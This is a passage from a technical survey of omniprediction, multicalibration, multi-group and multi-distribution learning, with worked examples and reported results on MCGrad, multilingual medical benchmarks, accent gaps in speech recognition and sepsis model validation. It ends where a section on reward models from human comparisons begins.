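\mathbb{E}[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), y)] &\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), \tilde y)] + \beta \\
&\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), \tilde y)] + \beta \\
&\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y)] + \beta + \gamma.
\end{aligned}$$

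This holds for every $h$ in the class, including the best one, so $p$ is an omnipredictor with error $\beta + \gamma$.

A little algebra connects these conditions to calibration and multiaccuracy. Write $\Delta\ell(a) = \ell(a,1) - \ell(a,0)$ for the extra loss of action $a$ when the outcome occurs. The loss is then $\ell(a,0) + y\,\Delta\ell(a)$, and because $\tilde y$ averages $p(x)$ in each case, any rule $a(x)$ satisfies

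$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a(x), y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(a(x), \tilde y)] = \mathbb{E}[\,\Delta\ell(a(x))\,(y - p(x))\,].$$

If the user chooses the action $k_\ell(p(x))$, the weight on each error depends only on the prediction. A calibrated predictor's errors average to zero at each predicted value, so decision indistinguishability is a form of calibration. If the action comes from a benchmark model $h$, the weight is $\Delta\ell(h(x))$, and hypothesis indistinguishability is multiaccuracy with these weights as the test functions.

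The predictor that gives every patient a 20% risk satisfies the first condition but not the second. The doctor treats nobody, which is the best possible decision for the imaginary outcomes and gives a loss of 0.6 on both real and imaginary outcomes. Treating only patients with a high marker would be worse on the imaginary outcomes, where everyone has the same 20% risk, with a loss of 0.7, but much better on the real ones, with a loss of 0.4.

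Gopalan, Hu and colleagues also define a single property, loss outcome indistinguishability, which requires the benchmark's loss minus the user's loss to be nearly the same on real and imaginary outcomes. This difference is never negative on imaginary outcomes, so it can't be far below zero on real ones, and omniprediction follows. The calibration and multiaccuracy conditions together imply loss outcome indistinguishability.

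### Which losses the guarantee covers

The test functions depend on the losses, so the predictor must pass more tests when the family of losses is wider. The easiest family contains the losses used to fit generalised linear models, including linear and logistic regression. Each loss has the form $g(t) - yt$ for a score $t$, so $\Delta\ell(t) = -t$, and the test functions are the benchmark models with their signs flipped.

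For Lipschitz losses, where a small change in the action can't cause a large jump in the loss, the predictions must be accurate on average over the cases where a benchmark model's output falls in any given narrow interval. For all bounded losses, the prediction errors must be uncorrelated with every bounded function of a benchmark model's output. The set of these functions can be huge, but if the benchmark models output only yes or no, it is barely larger than the benchmark class, and calibrated multiaccuracy covers every bounded loss.

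The first omniprediction theorem, by Gopalan and colleagues, is more restricted. It states that multicalibration with respect to the benchmark class is enough for all convex losses that satisfy a mild Lipschitz condition. The graph of a convex loss, such as the square or absolute loss, never bends downwards as the action changes. A fixed fine for any forecast that misses by more than ten points is not convex, because the fine jumps at ten points and then stays flat. The paper shows that the guarantee can fail for non-convex losses, and also when the benchmark class expands to include thresholds applied to its models.

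Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, extend the guarantee to bounded losses whose total rise and fall is limited, which include all bounded convex, Lipschitz and proper losses. For this extension, the test functions must include thresholds of the benchmark models. Proper losses matter most for users who act on a forecast, because any loss becomes proper after post-processing.

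### How to learn one

One way to learn such a predictor is to find its worst violation, correct it and repeat. Suppose that some test function $g$ has a correlation of $\delta$ with the errors. Adding $\delta g(x)$ to the prediction changes the mean squared error to

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - p - \delta g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2] - 2\delta^2 + \delta^2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2] \le \mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2] - \delta^2.$$

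The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most $1/\delta^2$ such corrections, or 100 for a $\delta$ of 0.1. In the hospital example, a test function that is 1 for a high marker and −1 for a low one has a correlation of 0.15 with the errors. A single correction changes the uniform 20% estimate to the true risks, 35% for a high marker and 5% for a low one.

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues also obtain calibration by alternating these corrections with recalibration, which replaces each predicted value with the observed frequency among the cases that received it. Both kinds of step reduce the squared error. Each correction requires a search for a test function correlated with the errors. If the search can guarantee a correlation of 0.1 and the target error is also 0.1, the paper's bounds are on the order of 100 searches for calibrated multiaccuracy and a million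 for multicalibration.

The paper's implementation takes fewer than 100 lines of Python. In preliminary experiments with several common losses, its predictor was always competitive with the best linear model trained for each loss and sometimes beat it. The paper also proves that applying one rising curve to one weighted sum of features can't guarantee calibrated multiaccuracy. A logistic regression that has been recalibrated once is this kind of predictor, which is why recalibration didn't help the doctor in the two-feature example.

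Another approach, the two-player game, treats the choice of loss as an opponent's move. Gibbs and Tibshirani start from the fact that proper losses are mixtures of threshold losses, in which a false positive costs $\tau$ and a false negative costs $1-\tau$. The square loss, for instance, gives all thresholds equal weight. If the outcome occurs and the forecast was $p$, every user with a threshold above $p$ failed to act, and their losses add up to

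$$\int_p^1 (1-\tau)\,d\tau = \tfrac12 (1-p)^2,$$

which is half the square loss. A predictor that does well at every threshold therefore does well on every proper loss, and checking a fine grid of thresholds is nearly enough.

The method first fits the best benchmark model for each threshold on the grid, then treats each further training case as a round of a game between two players. The first player assigns weights to the thresholds and raises the weight wherever the current predictor does worse than the model fitted for that threshold. The second player chooses a prediction that does at least as well as the fitted models on the weighted mixture, whatever the outcome. If this player knew the outcome's true probability, predicting it would be at least as good as any model at every threshold. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a suitable random prediction does just as well without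 this knowledge. In practice, the second player chooses randomly between two neighbouring values on the grid. The predictor cannot keep doing worse than the fitted model at any threshold for long, because that threshold's weight would grow until the second player had to correct for it.

However, the final predictor is random and complicated. Two patients with identical records can receive different risk estimates, and computing the distribution of one patient's prediction requires solving one small optimisation problem per training case. Gibbs and Tibshirani offer a non-random alternative that merges the fitted models in pairs. When two models conflict, the method calculates how often the outcome occurred among the disputed cases. In the three-group example, the models for 35% and 75% conflict on the lowest group, where the outcome occurs 30% of the time, so the merged predictor uses the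 model for 35%.

These methods also need far less data than the earlier ones. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best benchmark model for a single loss takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases. Okoroafor and colleagues put the alternating method's requirement at $1/\varepsilon^{10}$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, ignoring constants, the two requirements are a hundred cases and ten billion. Their game-based algorithm nearly matches the requirement for a single loss, so serving a family of losses takes almost no extra data.

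The comparison with a benchmark class makes this possible. When the true probability can be any function that varies smoothly with ten features, the worst-case error in learning it falls no faster than $n^{-1/12}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. At that rate, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data, whereas halving an omnipredictor's error takes about four times as much.

### Whether calibration is necessary

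Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that omniprediction is easier to achieve than multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy, which the early methods all relied on. With $n$ cases and a benchmark class of VC dimension $d$ (a standard measure of richness), omniprediction is possible with an error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The other two have an error of at least about $\sqrt{d/n} + n^{-2/5}$. For a simple benchmark class, and ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 takes about a million cases for omniprediction and 32 million for the other two.

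The extra difficulty comes from a conflict between calibration and multiaccuracy. To verify calibration at a predicted value, a developer needs many cases with exactly that prediction, so the predictor can use only a few distinct values. But multiaccuracy may require predictions that vary finely with the features.

Gibbs and Tibshirani also compared the methods on sales data from ten Walmart stores. The task was to predict whether a store would sell at least one unit of a product that day, and the benchmark class was 43 competitors' forecasts. The method based on calibrated multiaccuracy had the largest error, even larger than that of the best single forecast, which has no omniprediction guarantee. With 16 thresholds, the game-based method had almost no error after only 25 cases, probably because its starting mixture of forecasts happened to be good. These results are weaker evidence than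 the proof because they use the best setting found for each method, and because the calibrated method reused the same data at every step although its theory requires fresh data.

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that the proof in turn depends on measuring calibration by ECE. ECE counts every error at every predicted value, including errors that no user would notice. Suppose a predictor uses a hundred equally common values between 20% and 80%, and alternates from one value to the next between ten points too high and ten points too low. Its ECE is 0.1, but for a user who acts on everyone above a threshold, the errors among those people cancel almost completely.

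Okoroafor and colleagues define a weaker condition, proper calibration, which only requires the errors to balance on either side of every threshold. In the example, the proper calibration error is at most 0.002. Together with multiaccuracy, proper calibration is enough for omniprediction, and their algorithm achieves both with nearly the least data possible. The extra data in Gibbs and Tibshirani's result therefore goes toward achieving a small ECE, which a user with a fixed threshold may not need.

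Casacuberta and colleagues then show that omniprediction requires none of these conditions, not even accuracy on average, $\mathbb{E}[p(x)] = \mathbb{E}[y]$. They start from the fact that moving a prediction closer to the true probability never increases the expected loss of someone who acts on it. Any predictor that lies between an omnipredictor and the truth in every case is therefore also an omnipredictor, even if it is closer to the truth than the original omnipredictor in only some cases.

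One example uses the parity of a string of bits. With two bits, parity is like a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. All four positions of the switches are equally common, and each benchmark model can see only one switch. One switch gives no information about the lamp, so always predicting 50% is a perfect omnipredictor for this class. A predictor that gives 100% when the lamp is on and 50% when it is off is also an omnipredictor, but its average prediction is 75%, and the lamp is on only half the time. Someone who added up these predictions to estimate the electricity bill would get a figure 50% too high. A hospital that adds up risk scores to plan its beds could make the same mistake, because the guarantee covers decisions about individual cases, not totals.

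Casacuberta and colleagues prove that loss outcome indistinguishability does require calibrated multiaccuracy, in the form suited to the losses in question. Under the square loss, reporting 50% gives a loss of 0.25 whether or not the outcome occurs. If the benchmark class includes this constant answer, its loss is identical on real and imaginary outcomes, so the user's own loss must be nearly identical on both, which is the calibration condition. Subtracting this condition from the original requirement gives the multiaccuracy condition for every other benchmark model, with at most twice the error. The proof rests on two mild assumptions, that the loss has a neutral action like reporting 50% and that the benchmark class contains constant answers.

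The altered lamp predictor fails this stricter test. Always answering 0 has a square loss of 0.5 on the real outcomes and 0.75 on the imaginary ones. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that algorithms that aim for indistinguishability may give up some efficiency, because more predictors are omnipredictors than pass this test. Any improvement would probably be in computation or the simplicity of the predictor rather than in data, since Okoroafor and colleagues' algorithm aims for indistinguishability and already needs little more data than training for one loss.

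### Limits of the guarantee

An omnipredictor's guarantee is only as strong as its benchmark class. Always predicting 50% for the lamp meets the guarantee perfectly, even though anyone who looked at both switches would know whether it was on. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee but needs more data, and a class of all possible models would again require learning the true probability.

Developers must also fix the outcome in advance, so a predictor of cardiac events within 24 hours can't serve an actuary who cares about the next ten years. The standard guarantee also assumes that predictions don't change outcomes. When decisions based on the predictions do change outcomes, such as decisions about whom to tutor, Kim and Perdomo prove that a predictor of the outcome under each possible decision can still be an omnipredictor. It can even serve both a user who wants an event to happen and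 one who wants to prevent it. But the result doesn't cover people who change their own records, such as loan applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score.

### Whether ordinary training already suffices

One can reasonably argue that developers don't need to train for multicalibration separately. Every correction in the learning method above reduces the squared error, so a model that already has the lowest squared error in a very flexible class has no corrections left to make and should already be close to multicalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues made this case for neural networks in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2024). In *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen and colleagues found that isotonic regression, which only adjusts the final score, often did about as well as algorithms designed for multicalibration,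 according to Tax, Haimovich and colleagues in *MCGRAD* (2025). Hansen and colleagues also warned that multicalibration might reduce predictive performance.

The argument requires a model flexible enough to express the corrections and training that reaches the minimum. Logistic regression on two features fails the first condition. Tax and colleagues provide evidence from Meta on whether large commercial models meet both conditions.

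The MCGrad method adds an existing model's prediction to the list of features, then trains gradient-boosted trees to correct that prediction. These are small decision trees whose outputs are summed, with each new tree trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Because the trees use both the features and the prediction, they can find groups in which, say, a prediction of 30% is too low. Correcting predictions for one group may make them worse for another, so the method repeats the process on its own output. It stops when the loss on held-out data no longer improves, and if the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original model. Engineers choose the features that matter but don't have to define groups, which many of them found difficult.

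On 11 public datasets, with logistic regression as the original model, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. MCGrad also reduced the log loss, a proper loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily, by 10%. These gains are weak evidence about how well ordinary training can do at its best, because adding trees to a logistic regression also makes it a much more flexible model.

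The tests on Meta's live systems are more informative. In one set, all 27 original models were already gradient-boosted trees that their developers had recalibrated with Platt scaling. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, and those 24 versions went into use. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks likely cases above unlikely ones, also improved on 24 models and stayed about the same on the other three. Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking, because it applies the same rising curve to every score. The improvement therefore means that the original training had missed some information in the features about the outcome.

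On a second platform, MCGrad improved the log loss of 88.7% of 120 production models. In a later round with 65 models, the figure was 80.3%. The comparison there was with the same models without any added calibration, so a simpler method might have achieved part of the gain. The size of the gain also varied a great deal:

| Change in log loss | First round (120 models) | Second round (65 models) |
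|---|---|---|
| Most improved tenth | at least 26.5% lower | at least 16.3% lower |
| Median model | 1.4% lower | 0.9% lower |
| Least improved tenth | at least 0.02% higher | at least 1.75% higher |

Ordinary training had already captured nearly everything this method could add for the typical model, but it had missed a lot for a minority, and developers can't tell in advance from ordinary training which models those are. They can find out with little computation by trying a correction and checking it on held-out data, since MCGrad adds only about 20 microseconds to each prediction. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the problems to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations. They warn that the held-out check may also fail when the population changes after training, in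 which case the correction can make predictions worse.

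## Users who bring different cases

A model with an overall error of 5% can have an error of 50% for a tenth of the population, if it makes no mistakes on anyone else. In general, if a group makes up a share $P$ of the cases and the overall error is $e$, the group's error is at most $e/P$. With an overall error of 5%, the model could therefore be wrong on every case from a group that makes up 5% or less of the total.

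*HealMed* (2026) measures such gaps in medicine. It uses 1,000 medical test items in English and machine translations of them into eight other languages, with each translation checked and corrected by two bilingual medical experts. On the multiple-choice and logical-inference items, two open models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it, had almost the same average accuracy across the nine languages, 65.0% and 65.3%. But in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, for which less digital text exists, Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 points lower than in the other six languages, and Gemma's was 9.7 points lower. That works out at about 47% for Qwen and 59% for Gemma in those three languages, a difference that someone using the models in one of them could not see from the overall averages.

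Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 points. Gaps this small are hard to separate from the effect of question wording, since the experts' corrections alone moved Zulu scores up or down by an average of 5.8 points.

One person can also bring different cases at different times. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested live dictation systems in October and November 2026. On English read aloud in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had word error rates of 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%. A single speaker made these recordings, but the pattern held in recordings of 107 other people. In those, Zoom's system and three others lost 7% to 31% of whispered words, while six systems lost under 2%.

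### Conflict and neglect

Suppose 90% of people belong to group A, where 10% have some outcome, and the other 10% belong to group B, where 70% have it. A model that must predict one number $c$ for everybody has an expected squared loss of $(c-0.1)^2 + 0.09$ in A and $(c-0.7)^2 + 0.21$ in B. The 0.09 and 0.21 come from chance and would remain even if the model predicted each group's true rate. The squared term is the excess loss, which a better prediction could remove.

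| Prediction | Excess loss in A | Excess loss in B | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 for everybody | 0.0036 | 0.2916 | 0.0324 |
| 0.4 for everybody | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 for A, 0.7 for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimising the average loss gives 0.16, which is nearly right for A and far off for B. Minimising the larger of the two excess losses gives 0.4. If the model can give only one number, any move towards 0.7 helps B and hurts A. This trade-off disappears if the model can use group membership, because it can then give each group its own rate.

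A group can still do badly under such a model if training gives it little weight. Suppose the model stores a separate prediction for each group, both starting at 0.16, and training lowers the average loss by gradient descent with a step size of 0.5. Each group's influence on a step is proportional to its share of the population, so each step moves A's prediction 90% of the remaining distance to its true rate of 0.1, but moves B's only 10% of the remaining distance to 0.7. After ten steps A's prediction is almost exactly right and B's has reached 0.51. If the developer gave both groups equal weight, each step would halve both distances. After ten steps B's prediction would be within 0.001 of its true rate, and A's would still be within 0.001 of its own.

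Haghtalab describes an experiment of this kind in an earlier talk. Several participants trained a shared model, and their average accuracy passed 70% after 40 rounds of training. The worst-off participant's accuracy took 75 rounds to pass 70%.

A group can also be neglected because it has little data, and changing the weights doesn't fix that. In a sample of 1,000 people, about 900 are in A and 100 in B. Estimating each group's rate from its own members gives an expected excess loss of $0.09/900 = 0.0001$ in A and $0.21/100 = 0.0021$ in B, 21 times as much. Only more cases from B would reduce B's excess loss.

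A developer can distinguish conflict from neglect by giving a group more weight or more data and checking whether anyone else's results get worse. The language gap in medicine looks mostly like neglect, because the language of a question is clear from the question itself and the best models did nearly equally well in all nine languages.

### Whether worst-case training levels down

Critics object that worst-case training produces equality by making most people worse off. In the example, moving from 0.16 to 0.4 lowers group B's excess loss by 0.2016 and raises group A's by only 0.0864, but A has nine times as many members, so the average excess loss nearly triples.

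The effect on decisions can be just as large. The doctor in the earlier example has a treatment threshold of 25%, because a missed case counts as a loss of 3 and an unnecessary treatment as a loss of 1. With a prediction of 0.16, the doctor treats nobody, and the average loss is 0.48. With a prediction of 0.4, the doctor treats everybody, and the average loss is 0.84. Treating only group B would reduce the average loss to 0.30.

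The objection has merit when the groups really are in conflict. B gains from the change, and someone has to judge whether that gain justifies A's loss. It is usually better to remove the conflict by giving the model the information that distinguishes the groups, if the developer has that information and is allowed to use it.

Using the whole loss instead of the excess favours the group whose outcomes are harder to predict, as it did with the two hospital wards, and here it gives a prediction of 0.5 for everybody. When the model can use group membership, it can also make A worse off without helping B. B's loss can't fall below 0.21, and A's loss stays below that for any prediction between 0 and about 0.44. A model that predicts 0.7 for B and 0.44 for A, whose true rate is 0.1, therefore has the same worst-case loss as one that predicts both rates correctly. Minimising the larger excess loss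 rules this out, because only predictions of 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B bring both excesses to zero.

### A game between a learner and an adversary

Multi-distribution learning extends worst-case training to $k$ groups and any class of models. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, look for a model $\hat h$ that satisfies

$$\max_i R_i(\hat h) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max_i R_i(h) + \varepsilon,$$

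where $R_i$ is the risk in group $i$. They treat the search as a game between a learner, who chooses a model, and an adversary, who chooses how much weight each group gets.

In each round, the learner fits the model with the lowest loss on the weighted mixture of groups. The algorithm then estimates this model's loss $\hat r_i$ in each group $i$ on new cases. The adversary multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \hat r_i}$, where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Groups with high losses gain weight, so they count for more when the learner fits the next model.

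In the two-group example, suppose the adversary starts from the population shares and uses excess losses with $\eta = 5$. The weight on B rises from 10% to 32%, 47% and then 50%, and the learner's prediction from 0.16 to 0.29, 0.38 and 0.40. The excess losses are then equal, so the weights stop changing. Zhang and colleagues use whole losses, which would take the prediction to 0.5.

The proof relies on a property of the adversary's updating rule, which is known as Hedge. Over enough rounds, on the order of $\log k/\varepsilon^2$, the adversary does almost as well as if it had put all the weight on the hardest group from the start. If $h_t$ is the model and $w_i^t$ the weight of group $i$ in round $t$, then, leaving out sampling error,

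$$\max_i \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T R_i(h_t) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i=1}^k w_i^t R_i(h_t) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\max_i R_i(h) + \varepsilon.$$

The second inequality holds because the learner always picks the best model for the current mixture, and a model's average loss over a mixture can't exceed its loss on the group where it does worst.

The bound applies to the average over all rounds, so the final predictor chooses one of the $T$ models at random for each use. This can help the worst-off group while making the average error much higher. Suppose the model in the example must give everybody the same yes-or-no answer. "No" is wrong for 10% of A and 70% of B, and "yes" is wrong for 90% of A and 30% of B. Tossing a coin for each person is wrong half the time in both groups. Compared with always answering "no", this lowers the worst group's error from 70% to 50%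 but raises the average error from 16% to 50%. A developer can avoid the coin tosses by requiring one fixed model from the class, but Zhang and colleagues prove that this may need about as much data as training separate models.

### Collecting data on demand

Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class of models, the measure of richness used earlier. The table gives the number of cases needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

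| Approach | Cases needed | With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 50$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One group only | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 |
| Separate models for $k$ groups | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,000,000 |
| One shared learner, sample sizes fixed in advance | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,000,000 |
| One shared learner, sampling on demand | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 105,000 |

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm achieves the last bound, which no algorithm can improve except in its logarithmic factors. For fixed sample sizes, the table shows what the best known methods need. Sampling on demand means deciding how many cases to collect from each group after seeing how well the current model does on that group.

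Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) explain the saving with groups of unknown difficulty in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. Suppose there are 100 groups and a perfect rule exists. Learning the rule takes about 100 cases in each of 89 groups, 1,000 in each of ten others and 10,000 in the last one, but nobody knows which groups are which. Cases from one group don't help in learning the rule for another. A developer who must fix the sample sizes in advance has to take 10,000 cases from every group, a million in total.

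With three rounds of collection, the developer can take 100 cases from every group, then 1,000 from each of the 11 groups the model hasn't learned, then 10,000 from the one it still hasn't learned, for a total of 31,000. With only two rounds, the developer has to skip one of these steps and needs at least 110,000 cases.

Haghtalab and colleagues show that about $\log k$ rounds achieve the full saving for $k$ groups when a perfect rule exists. When none exists, their algorithm needs at most about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds, or ten for 100 groups. A speech company could follow such a plan by paying for recordings of particular accents.

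Sampling on demand can also place a heavy burden on the people who are hardest to predict. In the three-round plan, one of the hundred groups supplies more than a third of the cases. Haghtalab considers a participant's share unreasonable if it is more data than the participant would need to learn alone, or if part of it benefits only others. Arrangements that avoid both problems can require much more data in total.

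For simple models, sharing may not save any data. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study groups that have the same best rule but noisy labels, so that even the best rule is wrong in, say, a quarter of cases. One group then needs only about $d/\varepsilon$ cases. For $k$ groups, a shared learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ cases to find the rule and another $k/\varepsilon^2$ to check it in every group. Checking requires so many because it takes thousands of cases to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 26%, and one group's cases are no evidence about the error rate in another.

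With 20 groups, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a class with $d = 1{,}000$, a shared learner needs roughly 300,000 cases and separate models need 2 million. With $d = 50$, the shared learner needs 205,000 and separate models need only 100,000. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra cases that checking requires.

They also give the number of extra cases needed to avoid one form of levelling down. Suppose the lowest possible error is 25% in one group and 5% in another. A model with an error of 25% in both satisfies the usual worst-case guarantee, although the second group's error could be much lower. Matching each group's lowest possible error requires about $k\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$ more cases, because the developer doesn't know in advance how low each group's error can go.

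### Panprediction and step calibration

Multi-group learning has this stricter goal, requiring one model to do nearly as well in every group as the best benchmark model for that group. If the benchmark models in the two-group example are constants, the model has to compete with the constant 0.1 in A and the constant 0.7 in B, which no single constant can do.

Group membership in this framework depends only on the record $x$, so the model's input always contains the information that separates the groups. Groups can overlap. A patient may be over 65 and diabetic, and the best simple model for older patients may give a different prediction from the best one for diabetics. The requirement can still be met, because predicting the true probability does at least as well as any benchmark model in every group.

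Multi-group learning covers many groups but only one loss, whereas an omnipredictor covers many losses but only the population as a whole. Panprediction combines the two. Balakrishnan and colleagues call $p$ a panpredictor if, for every loss $\ell$ in the family and every group $g$ in a collection $\mathcal{G}$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), y) \mid x \in g] \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y) \mid x \in g] + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{P_g}},$$

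where $P_g$ is the group's share of the population and $k_\ell$ is the usual post-processing.

They obtain this guarantee from a condition called step calibration. For every group $g$, every benchmark model $h$ and every pair of thresholds $v$ and $w$, it requires

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))\,\mathbf{1}[p(x) \le v,\; h(x) \le w] \;\big|\; x \in g\big]\,\Big| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{P_g}}.$$

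The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ selects people whose prediction is at most $v$ and whose score from the benchmark model is at most $w$. The prediction errors among these people must nearly cancel. Setting $w$ to its maximum gives the proper calibration described earlier, applied inside each group, and setting $v$ to its maximum gives a form of multiaccuracy. The argument with imaginary outcomes then works inside each group as it did for the whole population.

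As with proper calibration, thresholds are enough because mixtures of them approximate any loss whose total rise and fall is limited.

Predicting 0.16 for everyone is perfectly calibrated for the population in the example, but in group B it is too low by an average of 0.54. Group B is 10% of the population, so this prediction meets the condition only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $0.54 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.17$. Predicting 0.1 for group A and 0.7 for group B meets the condition even when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

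Balakrishnan and colleagues use another game to learn a step-calibrated predictor. The adversary now chooses a group, a benchmark model, two thresholds and a direction of error, and the learner adjusts the prediction for each kind of case. If both players update their choices gradually with Hedge, each round needs only one new case. The final predictor is randomised and picks one of the rounds at random. The sample size is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms and a factor for the richness of the groups and benchmark models, which matches the requirement for one loss and one group.

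To produce a deterministic predictor, the adversary searches in every round for a test that the current predictor fails almost as badly as any. This search takes more data, but it ensures that at least one round produces a predictor that comes close to passing every test, which the algorithm can then find and keep. The sample size is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ for the best earlier method for deterministic omniprediction. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, a deterministic predictor, which gives identical patients identical predictions, needs about a hundred times as much data as a randomized one. Nobody knows whether the extra data is necessary.

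### The price for small groups

Adding groups to the list requires little extra data. For finite collections, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups need at most twice as much data as a thousand.

Small groups, however, get a weaker guarantee. The tolerance is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{P_g}$, so for a group that makes up 1% of the population it is ten times as large as for the whole population. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the group's average loss may exceed that of its best benchmark model by up to 0.1. For a group that makes up 0.01% of the population, the tolerance is 1. That is the maximum square loss, so the guarantee rules nothing out under that loss.

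This tolerance explains how panprediction can use one fixed sample when multi-distribution learning needs sampling on demand. To keep the tolerance in a group down to some level $\alpha$, the developer must set $\varepsilon = \alpha\sqrt{P_g}$. The sample size for a randomised predictor is then about

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{d}{\alpha^2 P_g},$$

where $d$ now stands for the richness of the benchmark models and groups together. With $k$ groups of equal size, $P_g = 1/k$ and the total is $dk/\alpha^2$, the same order as for separate models. Giving a 1% group the accuracy that the whole population had takes a hundred times as much data with a randomised predictor and a thousand times as much with the deterministic method.

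Small groups are therefore still short of data under panprediction, but one sample and one predictor serve every listed group, including overlapping ones, and every loss in the family. The hospital's actuary, whose patients were 2% of admissions, would still need many admissions but not a separate model.

### Users nobody listed

Before training, a panpredictor's developer has to list the groups as well as fix everything an omnipredictor needs. The algorithms also assume that the developer knows how large each group is. The predictor may not cover a new user whose patients form an unlisted group, even though a wide enough family of losses can cover new users with unusual losses.

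If the unlisted group consists of two listed groups that don't overlap, its errors are small because the errors in each listed group are small. But errors can be large for a group inside a listed one. Suppose half of group B has a 90% risk and the other half has a 50% risk. Predicting 70% for all of B satisfies step calibration for A and B when the benchmark models are constants, yet it is wrong by 20 points for everyone in B. A doctor who treats patients whose risk is above 60% would mistakenly treat the half with a 50% risk. A developer can't list the two halves as separate groups if nothing in the record distinguishes them.

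Broad categories also hide differences. In *HealMed*, accuracy averaged over all 14 models was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. A developer who grouped the three as "lower-resource languages" would find an average loss of about 17 points, well above the loss in Thai and well below the loss in Zulu.

In speech recognition, the benchmarks that developers choose serve as an informal list of the groups of speakers they test for. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 benchmark evaluations from the technical reports behind 16 prominent systems, released from 2021 to 2025. Only 12 explicitly addressed varied accents. The researchers then ran all 16 systems on eight datasets of accented English that the developers had not used. In each dataset, they compared a standard American or southern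 British accent with the accent that had the highest average error.

The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 to 26 points across the eight datasets, and it shrank significantly over time in only two. When a newer system did worse than an older one, the error rate rose more on average for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and significantly more in six. The largest increase from one system to the next was 65 points, for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda.

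Choosing the worst accent in each dataset makes the gaps look larger than they are for most minority accents. The systems also came from different organisations with different aims. Meta's MMS, the system with the 65-point rise, was meant to cover many more languages. Still, the results are what one would expect if developers notice and prevent deterioration mainly for the accents they test.

Methods such as MCGrad search the recorded features for groups with poor predictions, which reduces the need to list the groups. They can't find a group that the features don't reveal, and they need enough cases from a group to detect a problem there.

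Users can also test a finished model on their own cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study covered 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, each of which had already tuned the model on its own past patients.

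To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed more cases. The cut-offs could differ even if the scores were well calibrated, because the mix of patients also affects how many cases lie above a given score. But even at its own cut-off, Michigan had a larger share of false alarms, since 13% of the encounters with an alert there involved sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to validate it locally. This takes many records because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1,850 of 103,818 encounters involved sepsis.

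## Users who want different answers

No later outcome can show whether a chatbot's answer should have been short or long, as with the notes that accompanied the hospital's risk scores. Developers therefore train chatbots on people's judgements of answers, and the usual method combines everyone's judgements into a single reward.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

The starting point is a language model that has learned to predict text. It writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with probability

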